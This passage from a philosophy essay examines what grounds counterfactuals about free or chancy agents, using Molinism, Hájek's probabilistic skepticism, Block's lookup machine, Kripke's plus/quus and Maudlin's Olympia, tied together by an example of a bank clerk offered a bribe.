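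Jonathan Schaffer answers Lewis's question by making it an axiom that laws entail regularities. Armstrong's defenders then only have to give evidence that there are such laws. Busse (2022), in *Categorial Metaphysics and the Reality of the Inference Problem*, compares this to claiming that pigs can fly and, when reminded that they have no wings, making it an axiom that they fly anyway. Busse thinks a fundamental law is too simple to have any structure that would let us infer a regularity from it.

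It is also not obvious that Armstrong can explain why we hold laws fixed when we imagine other situations. Jaag and Loew point out that, whatever laws are, we can still ask why we hold them fixed rather than something else. Philosophers who believe in powers answer that the clerk's properties determine which laws she is subject to, so no exact duplicate of her could be subject to different ones.

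## From 1977: what an undetermined agent would do

In the world where a stranger walks into the bank at noon, deterministic laws and the state of the clerk's brain leave her only one answer. Suppose instead that nothing before her choice determines it, so her brain, her upbringing, the sum on offer and the laws of nature are compatible with her either refusing or accepting. What could then make it true that she would refuse?

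Theologians argued about this long before anyone had a theory of counterfactuals. In the 1580s, Jesuits and Dominicans disagreed about how God could govern a world in which people choose freely. The Jesuit Luis de Molina held that nothing determines a free choice, but that God still knows what every possible person would freely do in every possible situation, and so can steer history by arranging the situations. Molina called this "middle knowledge" because it comes between God's knowledge of necessary truths and his knowledge of his own will. Another Jesuit, Francisco Suárez, saw that the dispute was about whether there are any truths about what people would freely do. If there were a truth about what the clerk would freely do, an all-knowing God would know it.

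### David at Keilah

In *Middle Knowledge and the Problem of Evil*, Adams (1977) argued that there is no truth about what an undetermined agent would do. His main example is a Bible story that the Jesuits liked to cite. David is in the city of Keilah when he hears that King Saul plans to besiege it. He asks God whether Saul will come and whether the men of Keilah will hand him over, and God answers yes to both. David leaves, so there is no siege and no betrayal. The Jesuits concluded that God knew what Saul would freely have done if David had stayed.

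Adams looked for something that could make it true that Saul would have besieged the city, and considered these candidates:

- **An actual siege.** A prediction about tomorrow can be true because of what happens tomorrow. But Saul never besieges Keilah, so there is no event for the claim to match.
- **Logical necessity.** It is not a contradiction to suppose that David stays and Saul leaves him alone.
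- **Causal necessity.** Perhaps David's presence, together with the rest of the situation, would have caused Saul to attack. But then Saul would not have acted freely in Molina's sense.
- **Saul's intentions and character.** Saul did intend to attack. But a free agent can have a change of mind or act out of character, so this supports only the claim that Saul would *probably* have besieged the city.

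This has become known as the grounding objection. Adams noted that a prudent David could act on what people "would probably" do. The clerk's employers could too. The Jesuits needed more than probability, because they held that God knows infallibly what people would do.

Suárez had an answer to the last point. He thought that "Saul would probably attack" could only mean that "Saul would attack" is probably true, so it must be possible for "Saul would attack" to be true. Adams took the sentence to mean that if David had stayed, there would *definitely* have been facts, such as Saul's intentions, that made an attack probable. Similarly, "She would have a 95 per cent chance of refusing" describes what her chances would be, and does not imply that we are 95 per cent sure of a hidden truth about her answer.

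Two other cases seem to favor Molina. In one, Alvin Plantinga, who had reinvented Molina's theory, imagined a mayor named Curley Smith who takes a bribe of $35,000. Surely he would also have taken $36,000. Adams agreed, but thought this was true partly because Smith did take a bribe, and the extra $1,000 would not have made him less likely to accept. This explanation does not apply to a clerk who has never been offered a bribe.

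The other case troubled Adams more. If he had asked his butcher for a pound of ground beef, the butcher would certainly have sold it to him, and we normally suppose butchers have free will. Adams saw three possibilities. The butcher might have had a tiny chance of refusing, which we normally ignore. His character might have causally determined the sale. Or his character might have made the sale certain without determining it. Adams found the third hardest to believe, because he could not see what such certainty would consist in, but he was not fully satisfied with the others either.

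### Truths without a ground

Plantinga doubted that every truth needs a ground. He found it much clearer that some claims about what people would freely do could be true. Davison (2004), in *Craig on the Grounding Objection to Middle Knowledge*, points out that Adams's side needs only a narrower principle, that truths about a particular human being must be explained by that person's actual situation. Davison is still inclined to accept Molina's theory, and suspects it is worth accepting even if that means accepting unexplained truths.

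Plantinga also had a reply for anyone who insists on a ground. If the ground for "I did it" is the fact that I did it, then the ground for the claim about Curley can be the fact that he is such that he would take the bribe if someone offered it. Guleserian (2008), in *Ontological Determination and the Grounding Objection to Counterfactuals of Freedom*, argues that this reply makes Curley unfree, because that fact and the offer together entail that he takes the money, and so settle what he does.

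Adams made a related argument in 1991, in *An Anti-Molinist Argument*. Applied to the clerk, it goes roughly as follows:

1. On Molina's theory, God consults the truth that she would refuse before deciding whether to create her. ("Before" refers here to the order of explanation, not to time.)
2. God's decision helps to explain her existence, and her existence helps to explain her choices.
3. So the truth that she would refuse comes before her choice in the order of explanation.
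4. That truth is inconsistent with her accepting the offer.
5. If she acts freely, nothing that comes before her choice in the order of explanation can rule out the alternative.
6. So she does not refuse freely.

Adams considered the fifth step the most debatable. In *Molinism*, Climenhaga and Rubio also argue that people would not be free if Molina were right. Someone who believes in such truths but not in God can reject the first step of Adams's argument, because nobody had to consult those truths before the clerk existed. But this does not explain what makes them true.

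### Merricks on truth and the world

In *Truth and Molinism* (2011), Trenton Merricks argues that claims about what an undetermined agent would do need no special explanation. He agrees that truth depends on the world but, like Lewis, denies that every truth therefore has a truthmaker. On his view, "There are no white ravens" is true simply because there are none, and "She would refuse" is likewise true because she would refuse. Lewis had written that if such claims are true of people who never face the choice, they "just are true". Merricks disagrees, holding that they too are true because of how the world is.

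He also argues that demanding truthmakers for claims about free agents is a double standard, because claims about glasses don't have them either. Lewis imagined a sorcerer who would save a certain fragile glass by casting a spell the moment anyone struck it. "If someone struck this glass, it would shatter" is therefore true only if there is no such sorcerer. Neither the fragility of the glass nor its structure guarantees that, so neither can be the truthmaker if a truthmaker has to guarantee that the claim is true.

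This shows that the state of the glass is not enough by itself. But the claim about the glass could have been false only if something else had been different, such as its structure, the laws of nature or the presence of a sorcerer. A brute truth about what the undetermined clerk would do could have been false even if everything else had been the same. Merricks can reply that what she would do is itself part of how the world is. Adams had already considered a similar proposal by Suárez, that each possible person has the property of being someone who would do this or that. He answered that he had no idea what such a property would be, but admitted that it is hard to refute someone who claims to understand it.

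Merricks also defends Molina against an argument by William Hasker. Suppose the clerk receives an offer and freely refuses it. Hasker argues that on Molina's theory, her refusal did not make it true that she would refuse if she received the offer, because that would have been true even if the offer had never come. Likewise, accepting would not have made it true that she would accept if she received the offer. But she could not have accepted without making that true, so she could not have accepted, and she did not refuse freely.

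Merricks replies that she does make it true. By refusing, she makes it the case that she refuses in that situation, and the truth of the claim depends on that. He relies on a principle he calls "restricted centering", that if someone freely does something in a certain situation, then it is true that she would do it in that situation. Suppose you ask what Smith would have done if someone had offered him a bribe in Chicago at three o'clock. If I know that someone did offer him one there and then, and that he took it, I can answer that he would have taken it.

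Hasker objected that this begs the question, since he rejects restricted centering. In *Replies to Hasker and Zimmerman* (2011), Merricks answers that Hasker begins his argument by supposing that Molina's theory is true. The theory implies restricted centering, so Merricks can use the principle in his reply.

Dean Zimmerman had a better objection. Even if Molina's theory implies that the clerk makes the claim true, it might *also* imply that she does not, and then it would contradict itself, as Hasker argued. Merricks replies that Hasker's argument for the second implication contains a mistake. God cannot control whether the claim is true, and Hasker infers from this that the claim is more fundamental than the laws of nature. But on Hasker's own view of freedom, God also cannot control whether the clerk freely refuses, and her refusal is not more fundamental than the laws.

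Merricks seems to have the stronger argument here, but the exchange is about a clerk who actually receives an offer. If no offer ever comes, she never does anything that could make it true that she would refuse one.

Zimmerman also has his own argument, which Kvanvig discusses in the review *Molinism*. If truths about free choices can occur in any consistent combination, tiny, remote differences could reverse them. The clerk might refuse the stranger's offer, but accept the same offer if there were one more pebble on a beach in Chile. Anyone who knew this and could move pebbles would control her, and Zimmerman denies that she would then be free. Kvanvig replies that Molina's followers needn't allow every combination, but should say which ones they do allow. In *Modest Molinism*, Bergmann defends one version of the theory against Zimmerman.

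### A coin that nobody tosses

The same problem arises without God or free will if some physical processes are a matter of chance. In a story Stalnaker told in 1984, Tweedledee and Tweedledum toss a fair coin, but someone runs off with it before they can see how it landed. Tweedledee is sure that it landed heads and Tweedledum that it landed tails. Neither has any reason for his belief, but one of them is right. In a second story, the thief takes the coin *before* they toss it, and they argue about how it would have landed. Stalnaker thought we have little inclination to say that one of them must be right this time.

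Lewis and Stalnaker describe the second story differently. Some of the closest worlds in which they toss the coin are worlds where it lands heads, and others are worlds where it lands tails. On Lewis's theory, "It would have landed heads" is true only if the coin lands heads in all of them, so it is false. Stalnaker's theory requires a single closest world, but here several choices are equally good. He counted a sentence as true if it is true on every such choice, false if it is false on every choice, and otherwise indeterminate. If heads and tails are the only possible outcomes, the results are as follows:

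| Claim | Lewis | Stalnaker |
|---|---|---|
| It would have landed heads | False | Indeterminate |
| It would have landed tails | False | Indeterminate |
| Either it would have landed heads, or it would have landed tails | False | True |
| It would have landed on one side or the other | True | True |

The third row shows the disagreement over conditional excluded middle. Adams sided with Lewis. We can deny that Saul would have attacked by saying that he might or might not have, without claiming that he would *not* have attacked.

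Most people who are asked how confident they are that the coin would have landed heads will say 50 per cent. This favors Stalnaker, because if Lewis is right, they should be certain that the claim is false. Lewis's supporters could borrow Adams's point about "probably" and answer that people are really certain of a different claim, that heads would have had a 50 per cent chance.

Rubio (2024), in *Still Another Anti-Molinist Argument*, thinks Molina's theory requires something like conditional excluded middle, since otherwise God might not know enough to plan the world. But Stalnaker's version wouldn't give God enough knowledge either, because God would know that the clerk either would refuse or would accept, but there would be no truth about which.

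### A plate that might fly sideways

Hájek, in *Most Counterfactuals are False*, argues that Tweedledee and Tweedledum are both wrong, and that most of us make the same mistake every day. His slogan is "chanciness undermines wouldiness", meaning that if the coin might land tails, it is false that it would land heads, however small the chance of tails.

Hájek shows that we can contradict ourselves if we give the obvious reply, that an outcome with a high enough chance *would* happen. This policy also had trouble with twenty strangers who each offer the clerk a bribe. Suppose someone were to toss a coin 100 million times, with a one in a million chance of tails on each toss. Heads is so likely each time that, according to the policy, the first toss would land heads, the second would too, and so on. It seems to follow that they would all land heads. But we should expect about 100 tails, and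 the chance of getting none is about 4 in 10⁴⁴, so the policy also implies that they would *not* all land heads. Raising the threshold doesn't help, because we can always imagine a more biased coin and more tosses. We could deny that if each toss would land heads, they all would, but Hájek finds that step much more plausible than the policy.

Everyday objects also seem to behave partly by chance. John Hawthorne (2005) gave the example of a plate that, on a common interpretation of quantum mechanics, would have a tiny chance of flying off sideways if you dropped it. So it might fly sideways, and it seems false that it would fall to the floor. Hájek adds that if he jumped, he might not come down.

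Lewis called events like this "quasi-miracles" and thought that they count against a world's closeness to ours because they are such remarkable coincidences. Hájek, who credits Hawthorne with the point, replies that this would make remarkable events implausibly rare in nearby worlds. It would be remarkable for a fair coin to land heads 100 times in a row, so Lewis's view seems to imply that this would not happen in *any* series of 100 tosses, however many series there were. But with enough series, it would be even more remarkable if it never happened.

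Hájek does not think determinism would rescue ordinary counterfactuals, because their "if" clauses leave too much open. "If you had dropped the plate" doesn't specify how, and you might have dropped it to catch it with your other hand. "If someone had offered her a bribe" doesn't specify who, or how much. This is a problem for the colleagues' sentence but not for the thesis that the clerk's state settles what she would do, since that thesis is about fully described situations. Chance is a problem for both, because even a complete description of the situation leaves her answer open.

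### How to save ordinary counterfactuals

Some philosophers reply that in most conversations we can properly ignore very small chances. The colleagues could then speak truly in saying that the clerk would refuse, until a physicist joins them and brings up quantum mechanics. Stefánsson (2017), in *Counterfactual Skepticism and Multidimensional Semantics*, objects that for any point on the floor, there is only a minute chance that the middle of the plate would first touch the floor there. If we may ignore every such chance, it seems that the plate would not land anywhere. Defenders can answer that considering all the points together changes the context. But the original reply doesn't work for a clerk who has a 5 per cent chance of accepting, because that chance is too large to ignore.

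Another option is to say that these counterfactuals are indeterminate, as Stalnaker says about the coin. Hájek replies that the coin plainly might land tails, so "It would land heads" is neither true nor indeterminate. Stalnaker and Keith DeRose see no conflict, because they take "It might land tails" to mean only that, for all the speaker knows, it would land tails. Stefánsson objects that the plate's flying sideways is a real physical possibility, not just something we can't rule out. And even if Stalnaker and DeRose are right about "might", an indeterminate claim is not true, so on this option it still isn't true that the plate would fall, as we ordinarily think it is.

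Stefánsson's own solution is to accept "counterfacts", basic facts about what would have happened that do not depend on any ordinary facts. One such fact may be that the plate would have fallen, even though physics left another outcome open. This means giving up Humean supervenience and accepting that there is a fact about exactly how you would have dropped the plate if you had dropped it, which Stefánsson admits some people will find implausible. On this view, either Tweedledee or Tweedledum is right about the coin, but neither can have any evidence that it is him. Stefánsson compares them to two people arguing over whether they are brains in vats.

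Hájek thinks that if a further fact steered the coin toward heads, the toss would not be chancy. This resembles Guleserian's objection about Curley. Stefánsson could answer that the counterfact only concerns how the toss would come out and doesn't steer the coin. But then the counterfact is hard to distinguish from the bare truth Adams could not understand.

Counterfacts would also give little support to the thesis about duplicates. If they are not part of the clerk's intrinsic state, an exact duplicate could differ from her in what it would do. If we count them as part of her intrinsic state, duplicates share them by definition, but an atom-for-atom copy might not be a duplicate, and we could not find out whether it was by examining the two.

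### What the clerk's state could still fix

The remaining option is to give up claims about what would happen and keep claims about chances. Hájek allows that "The plate would very probably fall" can be true. He thinks we can properly *say* that it would fall, even though this is strictly false. Adams likewise replaced "Saul would attack" with "Saul would probably attack". *Probabilism* (2023) raises a similar doubt in ethics, where philosophers have often thought that whether the clerk ought to agree to meet the stranger depends on what she would freely do when she got there.

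Claims about chances are easier to ground. Suppose that if a certain stranger offered the clerk £5,000 at noon, she would have a 95 per cent chance of refusing. Her brain, the details of the situation and the laws of nature could make this true even if nobody makes the offer. The chance could differ only if one of these differed. Philosophers still disagree about what chances are, but the claim doesn't require a further fact about which answer she would give.

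If her choice is undetermined, her intrinsic state can fix at most how likely each answer would be in each situation. Suppose the bank made a thousand exact duplicates of her and presented each with the same stranger, in the same room, with the same £5,000. About 950 would refuse and 50 would accept, and nothing about those 50 beforehand would have set them apart from the rest.

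## From 1981: what a machine's state settles

The clerk's thousand duplicates are all in the same state but don't all give the same answer. Ned Block imagined the reverse, a machine that would give a person's answers without having anything like a person's inner state. Imaginary machines are useful here because their inventor can specify their whole state, which nobody can do for a clerk. Philosophers have used them to ask how much an agent's state determines about its possible behavior, and how much we can infer about its state from that behavior.

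### The machine that looks everything up

Block's target was a descendant of Ryle's view of the mind. In 1950 Alan Turing had proposed a test in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. One success might be luck, so a behaviorist will prefer to say that intelligence, at least in conversation, is a disposition to reply sensibly to *whatever* anyone might type. Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), improved this further by replacing "disposition" with "capacity", because a clever person who is paralyzed, or who has decided to act stupid, can still have the capacity. He even allowed the behaviorist to assume that someone can say, without circularity, which replies are sensible. Then he described a machine that has the capacity and, in his view, no intelligence at all. It works like this:

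1. The programmers consider every string of sentences that someone could type in an hour. There are finitely many, because there are finitely many strings of letters that anyone could type in that time.
2. They keep the strings that read as conversations in which one party always replies sensibly. To make the replies convincing, they imagine how a particular person, such as Block's Aunt Bertha, would answer.
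3. They record these strings on tape.
4. When the judge types a sentence *A*, the machine finds all the strings that begin with *A*, picks one at random, and types its second sentence, *B*. When the judge types *C*, it finds the strings that begin *A*, *B*, *C*, picks one, and types the fourth sentence. It continues in this way for the rest of the hour.

Since this machine picks its replies at random, there may be no truth about exactly what it would say. Block also described a version in which the programmers choose a single reply to each possible remark at each point, so that the conversations form a branching tree. An entry on the tape, together with the mechanism that would look it up, makes it true that this version would answer "No, thank you" to a certain offer.

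Block concluded that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of that pun as a reply to that exact conversation. Block compared the machine to a man who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. He ruled out only some ways of producing replies, so a programmed machine could still be intelligent. If engineers gave a machine general methods for learning and solving problems, its intelligence would be its own. Block would also count Martians as intelligent even if their minds were very different from ours.

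A two-way radio also produces sensible replies, but only because someone at the other end hears the questions. Block's programmers never hear the questions put to his machine. Once they have finished the tape, they could all die and the machine would answer just as well. So the machine's own state settles what it would say, even if the intelligence behind its replies came from the programmers.

Block uses his machine to challenge the inference from behavior to state. The machine is consistent with the thesis that duplicates would behave alike. Block quotes Dummett's remark that if a robot behaved in the essential ways, we would have as much right to credit it with knowledge of a language as we do a human speaker, even if its mechanisms were entirely different. If Block is right, two agents could agree in everything they would ever say even though only one of them thinks.

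In *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, Pelczar defends the opposite verdict. He imagines replacing a person's brain with a computer that works through a huge set of spreadsheets. It looks up the current state of the body's sense organs in the first column of the open sheet, makes the body perform the movement listed in the second, and then opens the sheet whose number is in the third. This is a finite-state machine of the kind Moore studied, with the open sheet as its state. Most functionalists, who hold that a mind depends on how a system is organized, would deny that this machine has a mind, because its internal organization is so unlike a brain's. Pelczar argues that only the relation between a brain's inputs and outputs matters, so a system with the right relation would think and, as a matter of natural law, be conscious. He and Block can agree about everything the machine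 would do and what makes it true, even though they disagree about whether to call the result a mind.

The look-up machine also differs from a person in how its counterfactuals are related. Much of what would make the clerk refuse £50 would probably also make her refuse £60. On the tape, the two refusals are separate entries, and someone could change one without affecting the other. A tester who has tried 300 branches has sampled the programmers' work but has not examined any common cause of the replies on the remaining branches.

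### Too big to build

The obvious objection is that no such machine could exist. Block cites an estimate by the psychologist George Miller that there are about 10³⁰ grammatical English sentences of 20 words. Suppose that 10¹⁵ of them make sense, a figure Block admits is arbitrary, and that an hour's conversation contains 100 sentences. That gives (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰, or 10¹⁵⁰⁰, strings, far more than there are particles in the universe. The tree needs fewer, because it contains only one reply to each remark. But if the judge types half of the sentences, the tree still has 10⁷⁵⁰ complete branches.

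Block replied that the machine only has to be logically possible, because the behaviorist was defining intelligence and an imaginary counterexample is enough to refute a definition. He added that the machine might be less far-fetched than it looks. Basic English has only 850 words. Real people misread questions, get bored and ramble, so a machine that only had to match them could combine a modest number of trees with some conversational tricks.

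Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of artificial intelligence research, held that the task of intelligence is to prevent searches from growing exponentially. A behaviorist could therefore require sensible replies without an exponential explosion. Block pointed out that this requirement abandons behaviorism, because it sets a condition on how the replies are produced internally. It might also count humans as unintelligent, if our brains only postpone the explosion long enough to get through a conversation. And it would count as intelligent a computer that predicts what you would type by calculating the path of every particle in your body, which Block thought was not intelligent either. That example is less convincing than the look-up machine, since something in the calculation corresponds to every step of your thinking.

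The size of the machine does matter if we use behavior as evidence and not as a definition. A computer that fits into a room can't store 10⁷⁵⁰ branches, so if it would reply sensibly to almost anything, it must produce its replies by a method that needs less storage. Knowing a limit on size helps here, as it did with Moore's machines, but it only rules out a complete table. We still don't know which smaller method the computer uses.

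Another objection is that the machine runs out of tape after an hour, or however long the programmers allowed for, while people can understand sentences of any length. Block answered that people are limited too, because they die. He conceded that if we ignore death, distraction and limits on memory, people may have an infinite capacity that the machine lacks. But to say what we are ignoring, we have to distinguish a person's language mechanisms from her memory and motives, and no behaviorist can do that.

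### Plus and quus

In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), Saul Kripke raised a problem for anyone who thinks that dispositions could supply such an infinite capacity. He asked what makes it true that a person means addition by "plus". Suppose you have never added any number as large as 57. Someone now asks you for 68 + 57, and you answer 125. A skeptic suggests that by "plus" you always meant a different function, "quus":

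- if *x* and *y* are both less than 57, *x* quus *y* = *x* + *y*;
- otherwise, *x* quus *y* = 5.

All your past answers fit both addition and quus. If you meant quus, you should now answer 5 to be faithful to what you meant. Kripke's skeptic grants that you know everything about your past, including what went on in your mind, and asks which part of it made "plus" mean addition. The problem is therefore not about evidence, as the new riddle of induction was.

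Kripke argued that it doesn't help to say you were *disposed* to answer 125 even though nobody had asked. One problem is that some numbers are so long that you would die before you finished reading them, so you aren't disposed to give any sum for them. Consider a function that agrees with addition for every pair of numbers you could handle and equals 5 for every other pair. Your dispositions fit this function as well as they fit addition, so they can't make it true that you meant addition rather than this function.

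The other problem is that people are disposed to make mistakes. Suppose the clerk adds up the day's takings every evening, and when she is tired she forgets to carry. For some pairs of numbers, she is then disposed to give the wrong answer. If she means whatever function matches her dispositions, she means some peculiar function instead of addition, and she never gets it wrong. Kripke thought that this misses the point of talking about meaning, because what she means by "plus" determines what she *should* answer, and a disposition only determines what she *would* answer.

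Kripke's argument assumes that there are truths about what you would have done, such as that you would have answered 125. Its conclusion is that a finite agent does not have enough of these truths, or the right ones, to settle an infinite rule.

### Ideal conditions

A defender of dispositions can say that what you mean depends on how you would answer under ideal conditions, with unlimited time, memory and attention. Kripke replied that we have no idea what would happen if someone packed your head with enough extra brain to take in an enormous number. You might go mad, or start to answer according to some rule like quus. We could exclude this by stipulating that the extra brain lets you carry out your intention to *add*, but that assumes you mean addition, which is what we were trying to explain. Explaining mistakes is circular in the same way, because forgetting to carry is only a mistake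 if the clerk means addition. Goodman met a similar circle with cotenability.

Jerry Fodor answered in 1990 that scientists accept laws about ideal gases without knowing everything that would happen if molecules were perfectly elastic. This is a fair reply to Kripke's remark about extra brains, but it doesn't remove the circularity. Physicists can define an ideal gas without mentioning the law they want to derive, while nobody has an equally independent description of an ideal adder.

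A device can add two numbers column by column from the right with just two states, "carry 0" and "carry 1". Given 68 and 57, it starts in "carry 0", reads 8 and 7, writes 5 and switches to "carry 1". It then reads 6 and 5, writes 2 and stays in "carry 1", and at the end it writes 1, which makes 125. Its table has 200 entries, one for each pair of digits in each state, and a rule for when the digits run out. Together, the entries and the rule fix the sum of any two numbers, however long. The device could not compute quus, because it writes the last digit of its answer before it reaches the digits that show whether either number is 57 or more.

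So a finite state can fix infinitely many answers. The device may be unable to finish a sum with a trillion trillion digits, but it can do any single step. If people add in a similar way, the fact that they mean addition might lie in how they would take each step.

Kripke thought machines raise the same problem. Real gears slip and eventually wear out. We call this a breakdown because the designer wanted an adding machine. Someone could equally well describe the object, worn bearings included, as a perfect machine for adding until next March and then printing nonsense. Its physical state and the laws of nature determine what it would do under either description, but they don't seem to determine which of this behavior belongs to its program and which is a fault.

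C. B. Martin, who had asked the phenomenalists what makes counterfactuals true, took up Kripke's problem with John Heil in "Rules and Powers" (1998). They thought Kripke was wrong to treat a disposition as only a collection of responses. In their view a disposition is a power, a real and fully present feature of a thing even if it never manifests. A grain of salt, for example, is finite but ready to dissolve in an unlimited range of situations, including in this cup of water, in any lake, and in water that will never exist. Similarly, a person who has learned to add has a finite power that covers every pair of numbers. Death and boredom stop the power from manifesting but don't reduce it, and a mistake occurs when something interferes with it.

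The example of salt shows that a finite thing can have dispositions for endlessly many situations. But dissolving in one lake takes no more salt than dissolving in another, while longer sums need more time and memory, and a person has a limited amount of both. The column-by-column device suggests how Martin and Heil could answer, since the power would only have to cover single steps. Mistakes are harder for them to explain. If the clerk's tendency to forget to carry is a permanent feature of her brain, they need an argument that it interferes with a power to add and is not part of a power to do something else.

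### Does a rock run every program?

Kripke doubted that a machine's physical state settles which program it follows. In an appendix to *Representation and Reality* (1988), Hilary Putnam went further and argued that every ordinary object follows *every* program of a certain kind. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, sets out the argument in detail before criticizing it. Take a rock between 12:00 and 12:07 and a program that alternates between two states, *A* and *B*:

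1. Light, gravity and other influences constantly affect the rock, so its complete physical state is never the same twice.
2. Divide the seven minutes into seven stages, and call the range of physical states that the rock passes through in each stage *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on up to *s*₇.
3. Let "*A*" stand for being in *s*₁, *s*₃, *s*₅ or *s*₇, and let "*B*" stand for being in *s*₂, *s*₄ or *s*₆.
4. The rock then goes through the states *ABABABA*, exactly as the program requires.

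The same method works for any other program without inputs. If having a mind means running the right program, it seems to follow that a rock has a mind. Putnam, who had once defended functionalism, took this as a reason to reject its computational version.

Chalmers replied that running a program requires more than going through the right sequence of states once. For each step in the program from one state to another, it must be true that if the object *were* in the first state, it would move to the second. The rock fails this condition. If a truck had driven past at 12:03, the rock might have ended up in a physical state that isn't on the list. Most programs also contain steps that don't occur on a given run, and nothing in the rock corresponds to them. If "if" were Carnap's material conditional, the rock would satisfy these unused steps automatically, just as the match that never got wet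 would count as soluble.

Chalmers required that the object would move to the next state in all, or perhaps most, of the situations in which it is in the first, however it got there. He did not mean counterfactuals of Lewis's kind, which concern only the closest worlds. Rescorla (2016), in *A Theory of Computational Implementation*, likewise holds that a system must move *reliably* between states as the program instructs, though he rejects other parts of Chalmers's approach.

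Even with this condition, a rock too easily counts as running a program that takes no inputs. Suppose the rock contains a clock, meaning any part that reliably goes through a long series of states, and a dial, meaning any part that stays where it is set. We can match the clock's states at the first dial setting to one run of the program. If some of the program's states don't occur on that run, we match the clock's states at the second setting to a run that starts from one of them, and so on. A true counterfactual then supports every step of the program. Chalmers concluded that such programs are too simple to describe a mind. A person's next state depends on what happens to her, while a videotape of her life would go through the right sequence but couldn't go through any other.

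Considering inputs helps less than one might expect in settling which program a machine runs. One machine could print 0 whatever number it receives, while another works out whether the number is prime and then prints 0 either way. If the first machine also has a dial and keeps a record of all its inputs, we can match its records to the second machine's states. Every required counterfactual is then true, so the first machine counts as testing for primes. By the same reasoning, Block's look-up tree might count as running the same program as a person.

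Chalmers therefore required the states themselves to have parts that occupy different regions of the object and change in response to one another according to the program. A fake can still meet this requirement if every part keeps a record of the previous states of all the parts. But with three parts, the records triple in length at every step, and after 100 steps they are about 5 × 10⁴⁷ times longer. Such a fake could not last long in our universe. Chalmers admitted that these fakes are still logically possible and that his account needs a further condition to exclude them.

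Curtis-Trudel (2024), in *Computation in Context*, argues that we could even accept that everything runs every program. Statements about what an object computes could still be informative, because their content depends on a way of regarding the object that the context makes salient. On this view, which program the clerk's brain is running would depend partly on the speaker, but whether she would refuse a bribe would not, since relabeling an object's states doesn't change how it behaves.

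### Olympia

If running a program requires true counterfactuals, then it depends partly on what an object would have done in situations that never arose. Maudlin (1989), in *Computation and Consciousness*, argued that consciousness can't depend on such facts. As Colin Klein points out in *Computation, consciousness, and "Computation and consciousness"*, this argument doesn't need Putnam's claim about rocks. Maudlin grants that requiring the right counterfactuals would rule out the claim that a rock runs every program, and then challenges the appeal to counterfactuals.

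He starts from the idea that what you feel at a certain time depends only on the physical activity at that time. A motionless object that has no effect on your brain can't give you a toothache or take one away. Suppose that running a certain program on a certain tape is enough for a toothache, as a computational theory of consciousness implies. Let Klara be any machine that runs this program. Her tape is a row of water troughs, where a full trough stands for 1 and an empty one for 0. She reads, fills and empties the troughs as she runs.

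Maudlin uses Klara to build a much simpler machine, Olympia. He first rearranges the troughs in the order Klara visits them when she has the toothache. If she returns to a trough, he puts a second one further along and joins the two with a pipe. Then he replaces her with a mechanical arm that moves from left to right, filling and emptying the same troughs as she did. The arm would make the same movements whatever the troughs contained, so it isn't running Klara's program and, on the computational theory, feels nothing.

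The missing counterfactuals are easy to add. Each trough gets a float chained to a copy of Klara. The copy is ready to continue from that point, but a block of wood jams its gears. If the water were not at the expected level, the float would move and pull out the block, the arm would stop, and that copy would take over. One more copy waits to carry on when the arm reaches the end. Olympia as a whole would now do exactly what the program requires for any tape, so she is running it. But on the tape that goes with the toothache, every float stays where it is and none of the copies moves.

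The computational theory implies that Olympia has a toothache with the copies attached but not without them. Yet the same arm makes the same movements in both cases, and nothing else happens. Maudlin added that someone could hang a thin piece of metal between the gears of each copy, so that the copy would jam if it ever started, or the chains could slowly rust until they were too weak to pull out the blocks. In either case, the theory implies that the toothache would vanish, although nothing has touched any moving part. Maudlin thought it much more plausible that the theory is false.

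Maudlin uses a pinball machine to argue that counterfactuals can differ without any difference in activity, which defenders of the computational theory might deny. Removing pins that the ball never comes near changes where it would have gone if launched differently, but doesn't change the path it took or why it took it. Similarly, suppose that two recordings show every neuron in someone's brain firing in exactly the same pattern, and that between them a surgeon cuts a connection that carried no signal on either occasion. On the computational theory, the patient might have been conscious the first time and not the second.

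### Deleting what is never used

Chalmers left Maudlin's argument for another occasion, but Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, used a similar one against him. A robot looks at a red square, and we assume that its program gives it a vivid experience of red. Its input never changes, so it never uses the parts of the program that deal with other inputs. We delete these parts one by one, until only a single fixed sequence of states remains. If the counterfactuals mattered, the experience would have to disappear at some point. But each deletion removes only parts the robot was not using, so Bishop concludes that the robot still experiences red at the end. By Putnam's trick, any ordinary object goes through some sequence of states that matches the robot's, so if the robot is conscious because of its program, every ordinary object is conscious too.

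Chalmers objected that the clockwork robot, unlike the original, isn't sensitive to its input. Bishop replied by imagining a fault in the original robot, so that its program receives the image of a red square whatever is in front of its camera. The original robot is now insensitive to its surroundings too, but its program and data are the same as before, and its experience is presumably the same as well.

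This reply is weaker than it looks, because the faulty robot's program would still respond differently if it received different data. Chalmers had already made this point about people who can neither sense nor move. Their brains would still change in the right ways if something stimulated the right areas, so we only have to treat what reaches the brain, rather than the eyes, as the input.

The clockwork robot also differs from the rock. Even after all the deletions, each of the robot's states produces the next through the same circuits as before, whereas the rock's states match the sequence only because someone has drawn up a list. We can therefore agree that unused parts of a program make no difference to experience and still deny that rocks see red. Maudlin preferred a view like this, on which experience depends on the causal structure that actually produces the behavior.

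Others have defended the computational theory. In *Conscious Computations* (1993), Hardcastle argues that Maudlin confuses an algorithm with the computations a system actually carries out. Klein (2008), in *Dispositional implementation solves the superfluous structure problem*, replies in terms of dispositions. He says the difficulty is that consciousness depends on activity while computation depends on structure, including structure that does nothing. On his account, the activity of computing depends entirely on changes in the intrinsic properties of the material doing the computing. A system can then run a program on some inputs without being able to run it on all of them, just as a clerk who forgets how to convert euros is still adding when she adds up pounds. Jamming the copies of Klara would limit what Olympia could do with other tapes but would not change what she is computing now.

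This view makes the idle machinery irrelevant to the toothache, as Maudlin wanted, while keeping the idea that computation can produce one. But anyone who holds it has to say whether the arm by itself is computing anything. Klein addressed such machines in *Olympia and Other O-Machines* (2015). Turing had described "O-machines", which can get certain answers from an unexplained "oracle" in a single step without working them out. Klein argues that a machine that merely replays a prepared series of changes is an O-machine, even if it would behave like an ordinary computer on other tapes. He thinks we should find out what kind of computer something is by asking which of its basic operations we could intervene on. Olympia does compute, but not in the way that ordinary programmed machines do, so what is true of Olympia need not be true of them.

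### Which parts belong to the present state

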